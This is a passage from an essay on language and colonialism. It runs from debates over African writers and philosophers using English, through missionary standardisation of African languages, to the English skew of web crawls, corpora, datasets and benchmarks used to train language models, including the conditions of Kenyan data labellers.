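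His own career does not quite fit the theory either, because schooling in English did not cut him off from his community's stories. He remembered them well enough to base novels on them. Perhaps his four years of schooling in Gikuyu protected him. More recent children have often had no early schooling in their own language. The Ghanaian philosopher Richmond Kwesi, in a talk reported by the University of Hildesheim (2025), described schools in Ghana that teach in English from the first day of nursery and give local languages a few hours a week. Many philosophy students there struggle to discuss abstract topics in their mother tongue, and some cannot easily translate basic terms for emotions or logic into Akan. Since 1948, the University of Ghana has accepted only one doctoral thesis written in Akan, on linguistics.

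These observations support part of what Ngugi claimed, that people who study a subject only in English find it hard to talk about it in any other language. Kwesi's account does not show that they are also estranged from their community.

### Wiredu on truth and fact in Akan

Kwasi Wiredu, who was born in Ghana and studied there and at Oxford, suspected that someone who learns philosophy in English might inherit problems that exist only because of the way English works. He called such problems "tongue-dependent". They may look like problems about the world, but they disappear when someone poses them in another language.

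Wiredu proposed conceptual decolonization, meaning that African philosophers should check whether the Western concepts scholars have used to describe African thought apply to it. He lists more than forty that do not translate neatly between English and Akan, the most widely spoken language of Ghana, among them "mind", "God", "truth" and "fact". If a concept does not apply, philosophers have to find out whether the fault lies with the concept or with African thought. Wiredu expected Africans to adopt some foreign concepts and to reject others as incoherent, in which case Europeans might want to drop them too.

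Truth is his best-known example. The correspondence theory, a very old theory in Western philosophy, explains truth as a relation between what someone says and a fact. On this theory, the statement "It is raining in Kumasi" is true because it corresponds to the fact that it is raining in Kumasi. Philosophers have long tried to explain what a fact is and how a sentence can correspond to one.

Osha, in *Kwasi Wiredu and the Problems of Conceptual Decolonization*, quotes the two observations on which the argument rests, that Akan has no single word for "truth" and no word for "fact". Dictionaries usually translate "truth" as *nokware*, but Wiredu takes that word to mean truthfulness, a virtue of people. An Akan speaker calls a statement true by saying *ɛte saa*, "it is so", and refers to a fact with a phrase like "what is so".

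Translating the theory into Akan replaces "true" with "so" and "the fact" with "what is so". The explanation then reads, roughly, that it is so that it is raining in Kumasi because it is so that it is raining in Kumasi. This is undeniable but explains nothing. Wiredu concluded that the relation between truth and fact is a problem in English and similar languages but not in Akan. The question of what it is for something to be so arises in both English and Akan, and a theory of truth that does not answer it has no universal significance.

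He makes a similar argument about existence. In "I think, therefore I am", Descartes used the verb "to be" on its own, but the nearest Akan expression means "is there, at some place". In Akan, Descartes would have concluded that he was somewhere, which is hard to reconcile with his later argument that the mind takes up no space.

The argument is clever, but it doesn't show that language confines thought. Using English may have led people into the problem, but philosophers have also reached the Akan result in English. Frank Ramsey argued in Cambridge in the 1920s that "It is true that Caesar was murdered" tells us no more than that Caesar was murdered, and many English-speaking philosophers now hold some version of this view.

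In an interview in Language Hat's *Sapir-Whorf and Translatability in Akan*, the speaker, evidently Wiredu, says that as an Akan who understands English he can see the correspondences despite the missing verb. Wiredu was not a relativist. He thought that human beings share a biology and understand one another across languages, and that they can therefore judge one another's ideas. *Can Philosophy Be Intercultural* adds that to understand a proposition is to know what would make it true or false, so anyone who understands it can evaluate it.

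It is also doubtful that a statement raises no problem just because it is a tautology in one language. Suppose a language had one word for both water and H₂O. "Water is H₂O" would translate as "water is water", but speakers could still use a longer phrase to report what chemists had discovered. Similarly, an Akan speaker can distinguish Kofi's remark about the rain from the rain itself and ask how the two are connected. The shortage of single words makes the question less tempting, but may not remove it.

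The analysis of Akan is also open to dispute. Wiredu himself cites an Akan saying, *nokware mu nni abra* ("there is no conflict in truth" in his translation), as a statement of the principle that contradictory claims cannot both hold. Here *nokware* seems to apply to what people say, not just to their honesty. Parker English (2022), in *Reading Wiredu, by Barry Hallen*, notes that J. T. Bedu-Addo analyses the language somewhat differently, and that support from research in linguistics would strengthen Wiredu's case.

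Neighbouring languages differ too. In Ewe, a language of Ghana and Togo, the most common translation of "truth" is *nyatefe*, which the philosopher N. K. Dzobo explains partly as correspondence between a claim and an objective state of affairs. So the contrast Wiredu found isn't a general one between African and European languages.

Osha, more impatient, asks, "It is alright to know all this but where does it lead?" He objects that Wiredu decolonizes in English, on problems chosen by Europeans. Osha also thinks that an oral culture has few and rather static concepts to offer in reply. That is a broad claim, and Ngugi's description of singers who keep coining words for industrial work and city life seems to count against it.

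The method seems to me worth more than the example, one might say on Wiredu's behalf, if philosophers treat it as a check.

 

A thinker who finds that a problem disappears when restated in a second language has good reason to re-examine it. In a related argument about experimental work on truth, *Looking across languages* (2022) argues that philosophers who appeal to "the ordinary concept of truth" need to study speakers of more than one language before they generalise.

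### Imperialism, resource or choice

The British linguist Robert Phillipson moved the argument from writers and thinkers to institutions. His *Linguistic Imperialism* (1992) also goes back to Makerere, though to a different conference. In 1961 Commonwealth specialists met there to discuss the teaching of English as a second language. Phillipson extracts five beliefs from their work:

- Teachers should teach English entirely in English.
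- The ideal teacher is a native speaker.
- The earlier children start, the better.
- The more English they get, the better.
- Using other languages much will lower standards of English.

Phillipson calls all five beliefs fallacies and argues that they made poor countries dependent on British and American teachers, textbooks and advisers. The experiment in Cameroon is some evidence against the last three, since the children who began in Kom were still slightly ahead in English two years after the switch.

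Critics replied that Phillipson had left Africans out. Brutt-Griffler's history, in which parents demanded more English than officials would supply, is one version of this criticism. In 1995 the Nigerian scholar Joseph Bisong offered another, arguing that Nigerians who send their children to English-medium schools are not dupes. In Bisong's view, these parents expect their children to pick up a Nigerian language at home and want to add English because it is useful.

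Phillipson's defenders can again point to the job market that made parents want English. But if forcing English on people and people wanting it both count as imperialism, nothing anyone does could count against his theory. The theory is easier to defend when it makes a prediction that could fail, such as weaker demand for English where good jobs do not require it, as in northern Nigeria.

The Kenyan political scientist Ali Mazrui and the linguist Alamin Mazrui took a position between these camps in *The Power of Babel* (1998). They agreed that English had served colonial control and that relying on it keeps African countries intellectually dependent. But English also gave opponents of empire a way to organise. The Pan-African Congress of 1945 brought Kwame Nkrumah of the Gold Coast and Jomo Kenyatta of Kenya together in Manchester with the American W. E. B. Du Bois and the Trinidadian George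 Padmore. No African language could have served all four. English still links Africans with black Americans and West Indians, whose ancestors lost their African languages under slavery.

Ngugi wa Thiong'o had already complained that Ali Mazrui's observations were often apt but suggested approval, or a sense that nothing could be done. He answered the argument that English promoted unity by saying that it united leaders, while peasants had backed anti-colonial movements in their own languages without tearing their countries apart. Tanganyika partly supports his view, since its nationalists campaigned in Swahili, although Swahili would have been of little use to them in Manchester.

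The Nigerian philosopher Olufemi Taiwo rejects the terms of this discussion in *Against Decolonisation* (2022), which separates two meanings of "decolonisation". The first is the end of foreign rule, which Taiwo supports and regards as largely complete. The second holds that Africans remain colonised unless they get rid of whatever came with colonial rule, including its languages and political ideas. Taiwo considers this second project a mistake and attributes it to Ngugi and Wiredu, among others.

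The argument runs roughly as follows. Colonisation is a political condition in which one people governs another without its consent. Nigerians and Kenyans have governed themselves since the 1960s, and have kept English, changed it and written great books in it. A language does not always belong to the country it came from. Describing these people as still colonised whenever they speak English treats them as unable to choose for themselves, which is what colonial officials used to think. Blaming colonialism for present language policy also excuses the governments now responsible for it.

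Taiwo is persuasive about the word, but his charge is less fair to Wiredu and Ngugi. Wiredu wanted Africans to shed only *undue* colonial influence, and said that rejecting everything of colonial origin would be madness. Ngugi blamed African rulers at least as fiercely as foreign ones.

Taiwo's argument does not answer the grievance of a Kenyan who cannot understand the English used in court, whether or not anyone calls it colonial. Litigants in England had the same grievance in the fourteenth century, when courts still used French although nobody would sensibly have called England a French colony. Parliament complained in 1362 that litigants could not understand what lawyers were saying for or against them, because French was little known in the country.

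### Facts and values in the dispute

Achebe and Ngugi agreed on most of the facts. Both thought that British rule had made English dominant and that contempt for Africans had come with it, and both wanted books in African languages. They differed over what a writer owes to different people, a question that no survey could settle. Achebe gave great weight to reaching Nigerians of other groups and readers abroad, while Ngugi gave more weight to the neighbours who had told him stories.

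Other parts of the dispute can be tested, though the participants collected little evidence. Researchers could count how many citizens can follow a court case or a novel in English. They could test Kwesi's impression and some of Wiredu's claims by giving bilingual students the same argument in Akan and in English and comparing how well the students handle it. It would be harder, but not impossible, to find out whether novelists who choose English reduce the amount of good writing in Igbo or Gikuyu, as Wali assumed, or attract readers to both.

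A few disagreements are mainly about definitions, such as whether Achebe's novels are "African literature" or whether a Kenyan who prefers English is "colonised". People tend to pick the definition that suits what they already value.

Ngugi's later practice partly met both men's concerns. He wrote his novels in Gikuyu and translated several into English himself, including the one the police commissioner had handed back. Few writers have the time or the publishers to do the same.

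## From missionary word lists to training data

When Ngugi wa Thiong'o wrote a Gikuyu novel in prison, he had to use a spelling system that missionaries had devised decades earlier. It did not distinguish long vowels from short ones, so readers often had to guess. Many other African languages were first printed in much the same way. Missionaries and their African assistants collected words, chose letters for them, decided where one language stopped and the next began, and named each one.

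Language models now learn from the books, dictionaries and translations that followed missionary word lists. Critics call both the earlier and the current collecting extraction, meaning taking language material or labour from a community while control and most of the benefit go to others. But taking material or labour does not always mean that others gain control or most of the benefit, and the colonial cases differ considerably.

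### Word lists from Freetown

Until about 1800 Europeans knew most African languages only from short word lists that travellers brought home. Systematic collecting began in Freetown, the British colony in Sierra Leone where the navy landed people it had freed from slave ships. *Les mots assujettis* (Irvine and Romero, 2015), a French summary of an article by the anthropologist Judith Irvine, describes how Anglican missionaries there collected about 250 words in each of more than 100 languages. They also drew a language map from what residents remembered of their journeys.

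This saved a great deal of travel, but some informants had been children when slavers captured them, and sometimes the only speaker of a language in Freetown had not used it for twenty years. Such people could rarely supply specialist vocabulary or the styles a language has for different occasions, so the descriptions made African languages look simple, as many Europeans already believed they were.

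The missionaries also wrote about "the Ibo language" as if one nation spoke it, but Freetown's Ibos spoke in various ways. Some who returned to what is now Nigeria could no longer understand the people there. The missionary Sigismund Koelle was surprised that the Ibos had no common name for themselves, and supposed they had lost it. More recent research suggests that the word "Ibo" meant "high lands" and was first used for a group among slaves in the Caribbean. Linguists later tried to create a unified Igbo, but they proposed either mixtures that nobody understood or dialects that only some people understood.

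In *Linguistics in a Colonial World* (2008), the anthropologist Joseph Errington describes a general pattern in which Europeans expected each people to have one territory and one language, and wrote grammars and dictionaries that made the world look that way. Migge (2020), in *Researching endangered languages*, quotes his judgement that missionaries produced "the single largest body of knowledge about linguistic diversity". Murphy's review of Errington's book adds that educated people in the colonies adopted the colonisers' methods, first to claim power and later to keep it.

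Africans had languages before missionaries arrived, and people knew whom they could understand. But speech often changed gradually from one village to the next, and a printer has to know which word to print.

Missions devised their own spellings for the languages they printed, often based on their missionaries' mother tongues, and rival spellings made neighbouring dialects look more different than they were. A conference in London in 1854 led to a "standard alphabet" by the Egyptologist Richard Lepsius. Printers hated its many accents, and missions that had already printed books mostly ignored it.

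Lepsius wanted all languages to be written in Roman letters. Derek Peterson's *Vernacular* (2023) quotes him calling other scripts an "almost impassable barrier" between foreign and European civilisation. Yet people had been writing Hausa and Wolof in Arabic letters for generations. Modern corpora rarely include those manuscripts, so researchers' counts of Wolof text leave out part of what Wolof speakers wrote.

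### How Doke unified Shona

The best-documented case of drawing a language boundary comes from Southern Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe. In the 1890s several churches set up missions there, far apart, and each began writing in the local dialect. Their representatives met from 1903 to agree on a common spelling, but failed to do so for 25 years. Herbert Chimhundu's introduction to a 2005 reprint of Clement Doke's *Report on The Unification of The Shona Dialects* describes them as behaving like defenders of their own provinces.

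The missions kept trying because a separate Bible for each dialect would have cost too much, and because the government would pay for schoolbooks in Mashonaland, the main Shona-speaking area, only if they settled on a single version. In 1928 they asked the government to find an expert. Doke, a professor of Bantu languages in Johannesburg, arrived in January 1929 with money from the Carnegie Corporation, an American foundation. The government appointed three missionaries to help him and to represent the dialects.

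| Dialect group | Who represented it | What Doke recommended in 1931 | Zimbabwe's 2013 constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zezuru | A. Burbridge | Basis of the spelling and, with Karanga, of the grammar | Not listed separately from Shona |
| Karanga | Mrs C. S. Louw | Joint basis of the grammar | Not listed separately from Shona |
| Manyika | B. H. Barnes | Include its words but not all its grammar | Not listed separately from Shona |
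| Ndau | B. H. Barnes | Include its words but not its grammatical peculiarities | An official language of its own |
| Korekore | Nobody | Admit its words sparingly | Not listed separately from Shona |
| Kalanga | Nobody | Keep it out of Shona and give it no official status | An official language of its own |

Much of the third column follows from the second. No church had its headquarters in the Korekore area, so nobody argued for Korekore. Doke himself classed Kalanga with the other dialects, but most of its speakers lived in a province that the government administered separately, where the main language was Ndebele.

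The committee also chose the name "Shona", which may have begun as an outsiders' insult. The people it described had identified themselves by clan, totem or chiefdom and had no word for all of them together.

Papers Past's *African Languages*, a 1930 newspaper report, quotes Doke as saying that he did not intend "making an artificial language". His claim had some merit, since he pooled words from four dialects and spelled the verb "to eat" *kudya* so that each district could keep pronouncing the *dy* in its own way. His alphabet had 32 letters, including eight unfamiliar phonetic symbols. The government dropped two of these symbols at once, and later committees replaced the others.

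Outsiders controlled the standardization of Shona, and they wanted a Bible and an orderly school system. But Shona speakers gained a good deal from it, and went on to write novels, plays and poetry in the new standard. In the 1990s a team at the University of Zimbabwe began building an electronic corpus of Shona and used it to make the first dictionary that explained Shona words in Shona. Chimhundu, who edited that dictionary, regards Doke's work as the foundation for all of this. Kalanga speakers benefited less, since for decades schools in their area taught Zulu or Ndebele.

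### Crowther and the Yoruba Bible

Yoruba is a different case because an African, Samuel Ajayi Crowther, did much of the work. Slave raiders captured him as a boy in about 1821, the British navy freed him, and he grew up in Freetown. He probably began as an informant for other people's word lists. According to the Dictionary of African Christian Biography, he then studied his own language as systematically as his means allowed. He published a Yoruba vocabulary in 1843 and later led the Yoruba translation of the Bible, which appeared in full in 1884.

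Crowther heard things that a foreign collector might have missed. In Yoruba, *ọkọ* means "husband", *ọkọ́* with a high final tone means "hoe", and *ọkọ̀* with a low one means "vehicle". He thought that writing should preserve these tones, as Carter-Ényì's *Hooked on Sol-Fa* (2018) recounts. (Much Yoruba text on the web leaves the marks off, so a model has to guess the word from its context.)

He also tried to express Christian ideas through Yoruba ones. Irvine and Romero praise the translation as literature, but some of its choices caused problems. The Yoruba Bible calls the devil *Eṣu*, the name of a messenger god who is tricky but not evil. In the 2010s Yoruba speakers complained that Google Translate was turning the god's name into "devil". The Bible is a likely source of that error, though by then dictionaries and ordinary Christian usage also equated Eṣu with the devil.

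Crowther received credit that few African informants ever got, including an Oxford doctorate and, in 1864, a bishopric, but he did not control the organisation he worked for. The missionary Henry Townsend, who had worked closely with him, drafted a petition against having an African bishop. According to Wycliffe, a Bible translation charity, Townsend argued that an African bishop would lack respect and influence however worthy he was. In Crowther's last years the Church Missionary Society changed its strategy. *Interfaith Engagement as a Threat to Colonialism* (Stevens, 2023) treats this as a colonial reaction against him. Young European missionaries took over much of the Niger mission he had led, and after his death in 1891 the society chose a European to succeed him.

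### Scripture, language codes and JW300

Translated scripture is unusually convenient for training a translation system. Verse numbers match an English sentence with its Yoruba counterpart, and a program can learn which words tend to correspond from thousands of these pairs, known as parallel text. The Bible is the largest source of parallel text for many languages, even though it has only about 31,000 verses and no words for buses or bank accounts.

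Missionaries also helped catalogue the world's languages. The American evangelicals who founded SIL International in 1934 trained linguists to translate the Bible. SIL's partner organisation has translated the New Testament into over 500 languages. In *Missionization and Language*, Dobrin (2021) describes other results of this work, including fonts for phonetic symbols, work on the Unicode standard for encoding the world's scripts, and the language catalogue Ethnologue.

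SIL created Ethnologue to plan its own translations. The International Organization for Standardization later asked SIL to develop ISO 639-3, which gives every known language a three-letter code, and put SIL in charge of assigning new codes. Yoruba is *yor*, Wolof is *wol* and Shona is *sna*. Developers use these codes to label datasets, and programs that identify the language of a web page usually return one. If a variety has no code, its text is labeled as another language or discarded.

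The codes depart from some colonial decisions. ISO 639-3 gives Manyika and Ndau their own codes, although Doke had put both into Shona. Anyone can request a change, and SIL publishes the requests, but SIL, a missionary organisation in Texas, has the final say on whether Manyika is a language. Smart and colleagues point out that some communities are unhappy with how the standard treats their languages.

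In 2019 the computer scientists Željko Agić and Ivan Vulić released JW300, a corpus of parallel text in more than 300 languages. They took the text from the website of the Jehovah's Witnesses, mainly from the magazines *The Watchtower* and *Awake!*. Each pair of languages had about 100,000 matched sentences on average, far more than most African languages had anywhere else, and the prose was more modern than the Bible's. Masakhane, a network of African researchers, used JW300 heavily to build translation systems for more than 30 African languages.

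But the website's terms forbade data mining. Researchers asked the Witnesses' organisation, an American publisher, for permission. It refused, and the archive that hosted JW300 took it down. The people who had taken text without permission included African researchers working on their own languages. Neither the volunteers who had translated the magazines nor the speakers of the languages had a say.

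*A Material Lens on Coloniality in NLP* (Held, Harris and colleagues, 2023), a study of language technology research, mentions JW300, a collection of Jehovah's Witnesses texts, as an example of religious text with deep ties to colonial evangelism. That description fits the Bible translations better, because several British colonies, including Nigeria, banned the Witnesses' literature during the Second World War.

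### Do technologists repeat missionary ideas?

Schneider and Migge, in *The colonial roots and continuities of AI language culture*, make the fullest case that language technology continues colonial practices. Missionaries treated languages as separate objects, each belonging to a people in a territory, and technologists still do. Colonial scholars ranked languages by how closely their grammar resembled Latin, and technologists now rank them by how much data they have, with English at the top. Missionaries offered to save souls, while companies offer to "help" communities join the digital world, usually without being asked.

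In a 2022 project called *No Language Left Behind*, Meta built a translation system for about 200 languages. Its researchers started with languages that had a Wikipedia edition, added others (especially African ones) that speakers suggested, and checked whether each had a standard written form. A language that no mission, school or government had standardised was therefore unlikely to be included. The researchers called a language low-resource if they could find fewer than a million publicly available pairs of translated sentences linking it with any other language on the list.

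The history of ISO 639-3 is the best evidence for Schneider and Migge's argument, because the same organisation and the same list connect missionary work with modern technology. The parallels in attitude are weaker evidence. European states also imposed standard languages on their own peasants, and *Multilingualism and AI* (Schneider, 2022) attributes the idea of a language as a fixed system largely to writing and print, so technologists might have arrived at it without any colonies. What people do with such ideas also matters. Meta's researchers interviewed 44 speakers of low-resource languages and released the finished model for free non-commercial use. Schneider and Migge themselves accept that AI has no equivalent of slavery and colonial killing.

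The linguist Steven Bird, who works with Aboriginal communities in northern Australia, writes in *Decolonising Speech and Language Technology* (2020) that Indigenous people often react badly to the idea that their languages are data for the taking. In many communities, particular people have authority over particular stories and knowledge. A researcher who records whatever is available and builds a system from it bypasses those people, and may weaken the arrangements that keep the language in use. Bird wants researchers to begin by asking what a community is trying to do, and to accept that the answer may not involve language technology.

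Another reason to distrust the label "low-resource" is that it suggests the remedy is more data, whoever ends up holding it. CASTAC, a blog on the anthropology of technology, compares the label to old maps that showed Africa as a blank space for outsiders to civilise. Yoruba has a complete Bible and more than a century of newspapers, but researchers still call it low-resource because they count only digital material.

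### Who does the research

Held and colleagues tried to measure coloniality, meaning patterns of power and valuation that began under colonial rule and outlasted it. They collected 58,000 research papers on language technology published up to September 2022 and used email addresses and institutions to work out where the authors were based. Then they picked recent papers to represent successive stages of the work.

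| Stage | Papers used to represent it | Share from Africa | Share from South America |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making datasets | 2,447 from a conference on language resources | 0.54% | 2.12% |
| Building models | 4,940 that announce "our model", "our method" or similar | 0.28% | 0.33% |
| Use in products | 97 from industry sessions and workshops | None | None |

The two regions together have 16.4 per cent of the world's internet users. Held and colleagues conclude that inequality along colonial lines grows as the work moves from raw text towards products.

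The figures support this for South America. Africa's percentage falls mostly because the totals differ, since both shares come to about 14 papers. The African share is small from the start, although counting papers by author location misses Africans who work abroad. A sample of 97 papers is also weak evidence about products, because many companies never publish. China's share rises from 3.5 per cent of the dataset papers to 29.4 per cent of the modelling papers. Foreign powers once controlled parts of China too, so a colonial past does not determine a country's position. Money and state support probably explain a lot of the difference.

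Researchers study more languages than they used to, but they still divide their attention about as unequally as they did decades ago. They also tend to test models in new languages by translating English tests. In one widely used test of this kind, 13 of the 47 encyclopedia articles are mainly about North America, 11 about Europe, and one about Africa. A model can therefore do well on such a test in another language while knowing little about the places where people speak that language.

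Computing power and money are even more concentrated. In *Strategic Geopolitical Competition and Africa’s AI Future*, Okolo (2026) cites an estimate that only about 5 per cent of African AI researchers have the computing power they need. African AI start-ups raised $14 million in the third quarter of 2025, or 0.03 per cent of the world total.

### Data colonialism and the people who label data

Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias go further than Held and colleagues. *The Costs of Connection* (2019) argues that companies are carrying out a new kind of colonialism by taking over human life and turning it into data. They say companies treat data as old empires treated land, as if it were simply there for the taking. Couldry and Mejias do not claim that the violence is comparable, only that both kinds of taking serve to supply a new economic order with cheap resources.

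Under this theory, an office worker in London is also colonised, so the theory is less useful for explaining why Kenyans and Britons fare so differently. *Decolonial AI* (2020), by Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac, follows the geography of historical colonialism more closely. Its examples include companies that test risky systems in countries with weak legal protection, and companies that send poorly paid labelling work to former colonies.

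Kenya has become the best-known site of such work. In January 2023 the journalist Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* on Kenyans who had labelled text for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. They worked in Nairobi for an American contractor, Sama. OpenAI wanted to train a program to detect toxic text, so the workers had to read thousands of examples and mark what each contained. Many of the examples described child abuse, torture or suicide in detail.

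The workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI's contracts set an hourly rate of $12.50. Sama replied that the rate also covered its other costs, and that workers could earn up to $3.74 after tax. Workers told Perrigo that they had to handle 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, but Sama put the number at 70. One man described recurring visions after reading a passage about a man and a dog. Sama ended the work in February 2022, eight months early.

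In July 2023, four former workers asked Kenya's parliament to investigate. The main court cases concern a related job, removing violent posts from Facebook, which Sama also did under contract. A group of 184 moderators sued Sama, Meta and a second contractor in 2023 over their dismissal. Meta replied that Kenyan courts had no authority over it because it was a foreign company and had not employed the moderators. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument in September 2024 and allowed the case to go ahead. The ruling also matters to data labellers, because they too usually work for a contractor. In papers filed with the court, a Nairobi psychiatrist reported post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 moderators.

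Workers have also organised. More than 150 people who had worked on Facebook, TikTok or ChatGPT voted in May 2023 to form an African Content Moderators Union, and Nairobi's labellers have since set up a Data Labelers Association. (Whether African workers have influenced the vocabulary of chatbots is a separate question.)

### How far the comparison holds

Missionaries in Freetown who wrote down Yoruba did not leave anyone with less Yoruba, but they gained authority over which forms were correct, what got printed and who could teach it. Copying text today also takes nothing away, which is an obvious objection to calling any of this extraction. A Yoruba newspaper still has its archive after a company has copied it, whereas a mine is empty once the ore has gone. But because the objection applies equally to both periods, language collecting then and now, leaving out land and gold, are more alike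 than it suggests.

The difference in force is much larger. Doke's spelling reached children through schools that a colonial government paid for, in a country that a British company had conquered four decades earlier. No army forces people to use a chatbot, and a Wolof speaker can ignore one far more easily than a pupil in 1932 could ignore a schoolbook. "Colonialism" seems to me the wrong word for copying web pages, despite what Couldry and Mejias argue.

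"Extraction" fits the labelling work best, because the work can use up a worker's hours and health. Defenders of outsourcing reply that the workers chose these jobs and that the alternatives in Nairobi were often worse. They may be right about the alternatives, but other people had determined what those were, as they had for parents who chose English schooling in colonial Kenya. The two choices are probably connected, because the work required people who read English well and would accept less than $4 an hour, and English-language schools in a poor country produce many such people.

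For text, the answer depends on who can refuse, who gets credit and who earns money from the result. Shona speakers had little control over how their language was standardised but gained a literature from it. Crowther received credit but not control. Masakhane's members published research under their own names but relied on text that someone else owned. Communities that write their own data licences are trying to change this. Most people whose writing ends up in a training corpus get neither credit nor payment, though they may get a useful product. The publisher of *The Watchtower* could get its Yoruba text withdrawn, but a Yoruba speaker who has posted on public web pages for ten years has no practical way to do the same.

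## How web text and tokenization favour a few languages

Common Crawl, an American non-profit, copies part of the public web about once a month and gives the copies away. Its October 2026 crawl contains 2.16 billion pages. Many language model developers start from these files, so a language that is rare in them is usually rare in the training data too.

### What the crawler collects

The table compares each language's share of web pages with the share of the world's people who speak it. Detection software labels each page with its main language. The speaker shares for English and Chinese come from Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026), in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*. Most of the page shares come from Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, and from *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026).

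| Language | Share of people who speak it | Share of crawled pages | Crawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 18.5% | 40.6% | July 2026 |
| Chinese | 14.3% | 5.0% | March 2026 |
| Arabic | about 4.5% | 0.65% | July 2026 |
| Amharic | about 0.7% | 0.0046% | August 2026 |

English has more than twice the pages that its number of speakers would predict. Chinese has about a third, and Amharic less than a hundredth. In a crawl the size of October's, Amharic would have about 100,000 pages and English nearly 880 million. (The Amharic share is from Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, a machine-written report that draws on Common Crawl's own statistics.)

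Colonial schooling alone does not easily explain the shortage of Amharic web text. Ethiopia was under foreign rule for only about five years, and its federal government works in Amharic. Poverty and late internet access must explain much of the shortage.

*AfrIFact* (2026), a fact-checking dataset, lists how much text other African languages have in MADLAD-400, a widely used corpus built from web crawls. Swahili has 2,400 megabytes, Hausa 630 and Yoruba 239. Yoruba has 46 million speakers, so its share is about five letters per speaker. Shona has slightly more text than Yoruba and a quarter as many speakers. Russian accounts for 13.3 per cent of the documents in FineWeb2, a newer corpus of more than four billion documents in languages other than English. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Masakhane network, puts the share for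 all African languages together at less than 0.5 per cent.

Nobody knows exactly how much of the web is in English. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* put English at 49.5 per cent of websites in August 2026. OBDILCI, an observatory of linguistic diversity online, puts it at 20 per cent of web pages, with Chinese at 19. The estimates differ partly because of how they count sites in several languages. In an example from OBDILCI's *W3Techs Multilingualism Bias*, five websites have 62 pages between them. Three of the sites contain some English, but English fills 25 pages, or 40 per cent of the total. Counting all three as English sites would give 60 per cent.

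OBDILCI partly estimates its figures, and its Chinese share falls to under 3 per cent among the million most visited sites. The web as a whole may be much less English than Common Crawl's copy of it, but a model trained on the crawl learns from that copy.

The crawler finds new pages by following links, and it gives priority to sites that many others link to. This makes the sites of digitally marginalised communities less likely to be included (Mozilla Foundation, 2024). A Wolof site with few links to it may never be crawled. Common Crawl acknowledges that its data "has always been biased towards English content", and since October 2024 it has asked volunteers for addresses of sites in other languages. By September 2025, 67 people had helped to add more than 4,700 addresses, a tiny number compared with the crawl's two billion pages, though each address can lead the crawler to many more.

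### How detection and filtering discard African text

Common Crawl's language detector, CLD2, recognises 160 languages. Africa alone has more than 2,000, so a developer who searches for pages by language will find none for at least 1,840 of them.

Newer detectors have far more labels, but more labels cannot stop a small error rate on English pages from contaminating a rare language's corpus. For example, a detector might correctly label all 100,000 web pages in a hypothetical African language that uses Latin letters, and mistake only one English page in 10,000 for that language. With 880 million English pages, that would add 88,000 wrong ones, so nearly half of the African language's corpus would be English. The same error rate in the other direction would put only ten African pages into the English corpus, too few to notice.

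Adelani (2022), in *Natural Language Processing for African Languages*, found that ready-made word representations for Yoruba and Twi were poor because the text behind them was scarce or low in quality. These representations are lists of numbers meant to place words with similar meanings close together. Representations trained on a carefully chosen corpus did better.

Language models also struggle to tell African languages apart. Azime and colleagues report that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, correctly identified African languages 80 per cent of the time and western, northern and southern European languages 98 per cent of the time. Developers need better tests to improve on this. Common Crawl and language communities built one, *CommonLID* (2026), which covers 109 languages and uses real web text.

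Once pages have labels, developers filter them. They typically remove repeated paragraphs, then score each page with a small language model and drop pages that differ too much from the prose it was trained on. This is useful because much of the web is spam, menus and lists. But a filter that removes half of the English pages still leaves more than 400 million. Losing half its pages may leave a smaller language with too little text to be worth including.

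Some filters also remove ordinary African writing. *GlotCC* (2024), a web corpus for minority languages whose detector has more than 2,000 labels, leaves out documents in which the detector finds several languages, because such documents are often junk. The filtered collections were largely accurate, averaging 93 per cent in the right language across the 653 that the makers checked. But people in Dakar commonly mix Wolof with French, and people in Nairobi mix Swahili with English, so a rule against mixed pages discards text written the way many of them write.

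Minimum length limits can also discard useful text in some languages. One Zulu word often expresses what takes three or four in English, so a Zulu page of 40 words can contain as much information as an English page of 60. A developer who drops every page with fewer than 50 words would lose the Zulu page and keep the English one. *DCAD-2000* (2025), a dataset of more than 2,000 languages, avoids fixed limits for this reason and instead detects documents that are unusual for their own language. That should be fairer, although it requires enough clean text in each language to show what is usual.

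### English in datasets, papers and tests

English is even more dominant in the material that researchers prepare by hand. Wilson and colleagues collected information on about 554,000 datasets from Hugging Face, a website where developers share data and models. English made up 57.4 per cent of the data by volume and 79.4 per cent of downloads. (Uploaders supply the language labels themselves, and many don't bother.)

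The leading conferences on language technology publish in English, so researchers in Lagos and Beijing write their papers in English. Adelani's dissertation on African languages, written at a German university, is in English with a summary in German. English gives these researchers a worldwide audience, as it did for Achebe, but Yoruba speakers who don't know English cannot read the research on Yoruba.

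Tests influence what developers improve. As Burkert and colleagues point out, a model can pass a test translated from English without knowing the language's grammar well. For M-GATE, linguists instead wrote sentences that depend on points of grammar that English lacks, and asked models whether each sentence was correct. The best model scored only 0.36, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models mostly accepted ungrammatical sentences. The linguists had deliberately kept the sentences that models found hardest, so models fail less often on everyday text than the score suggests.

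M-GATE includes only languages with a settled spelling, a widely accepted standard and an authority that sets correct usage. It leaves out Kurdish, which has two competing standards and two scripts. Marking answers right or wrong is hard without such a standard, but the rule means that a language needs something like Doke's committee before it can be included.

### Are 2,000 large languages missing from the web?

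Khanna and Li (2025), in *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*, tried to measure the mismatch between speech and the web for 7,613 languages. They gave each language two scores, one for vitality and one for digital presence. The vitality score combines the number of native speakers with a rating of how securely parents pass the language to their children and how much institutions use it. The digital presence score covers a November 2023 web crawl, Wikipedia, Hugging Face and a catalogue of language archives.

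Splitting the scales for vitality and online presence gives four groups of languages. "Strongholds", which score high on both, make up 33 per cent of languages, and "Fading Voices", which score low on both, make up 36 per cent. "Digital Echoes", which have more presence online than their vitality would suggest, make up 6 per cent. "Invisible Giants", which are strong in speech but weak online, make up 27 per cent, or about 2,000 languages. Many of them are in Africa, South and Southeast Asia and the Indigenous regions of the Americas.

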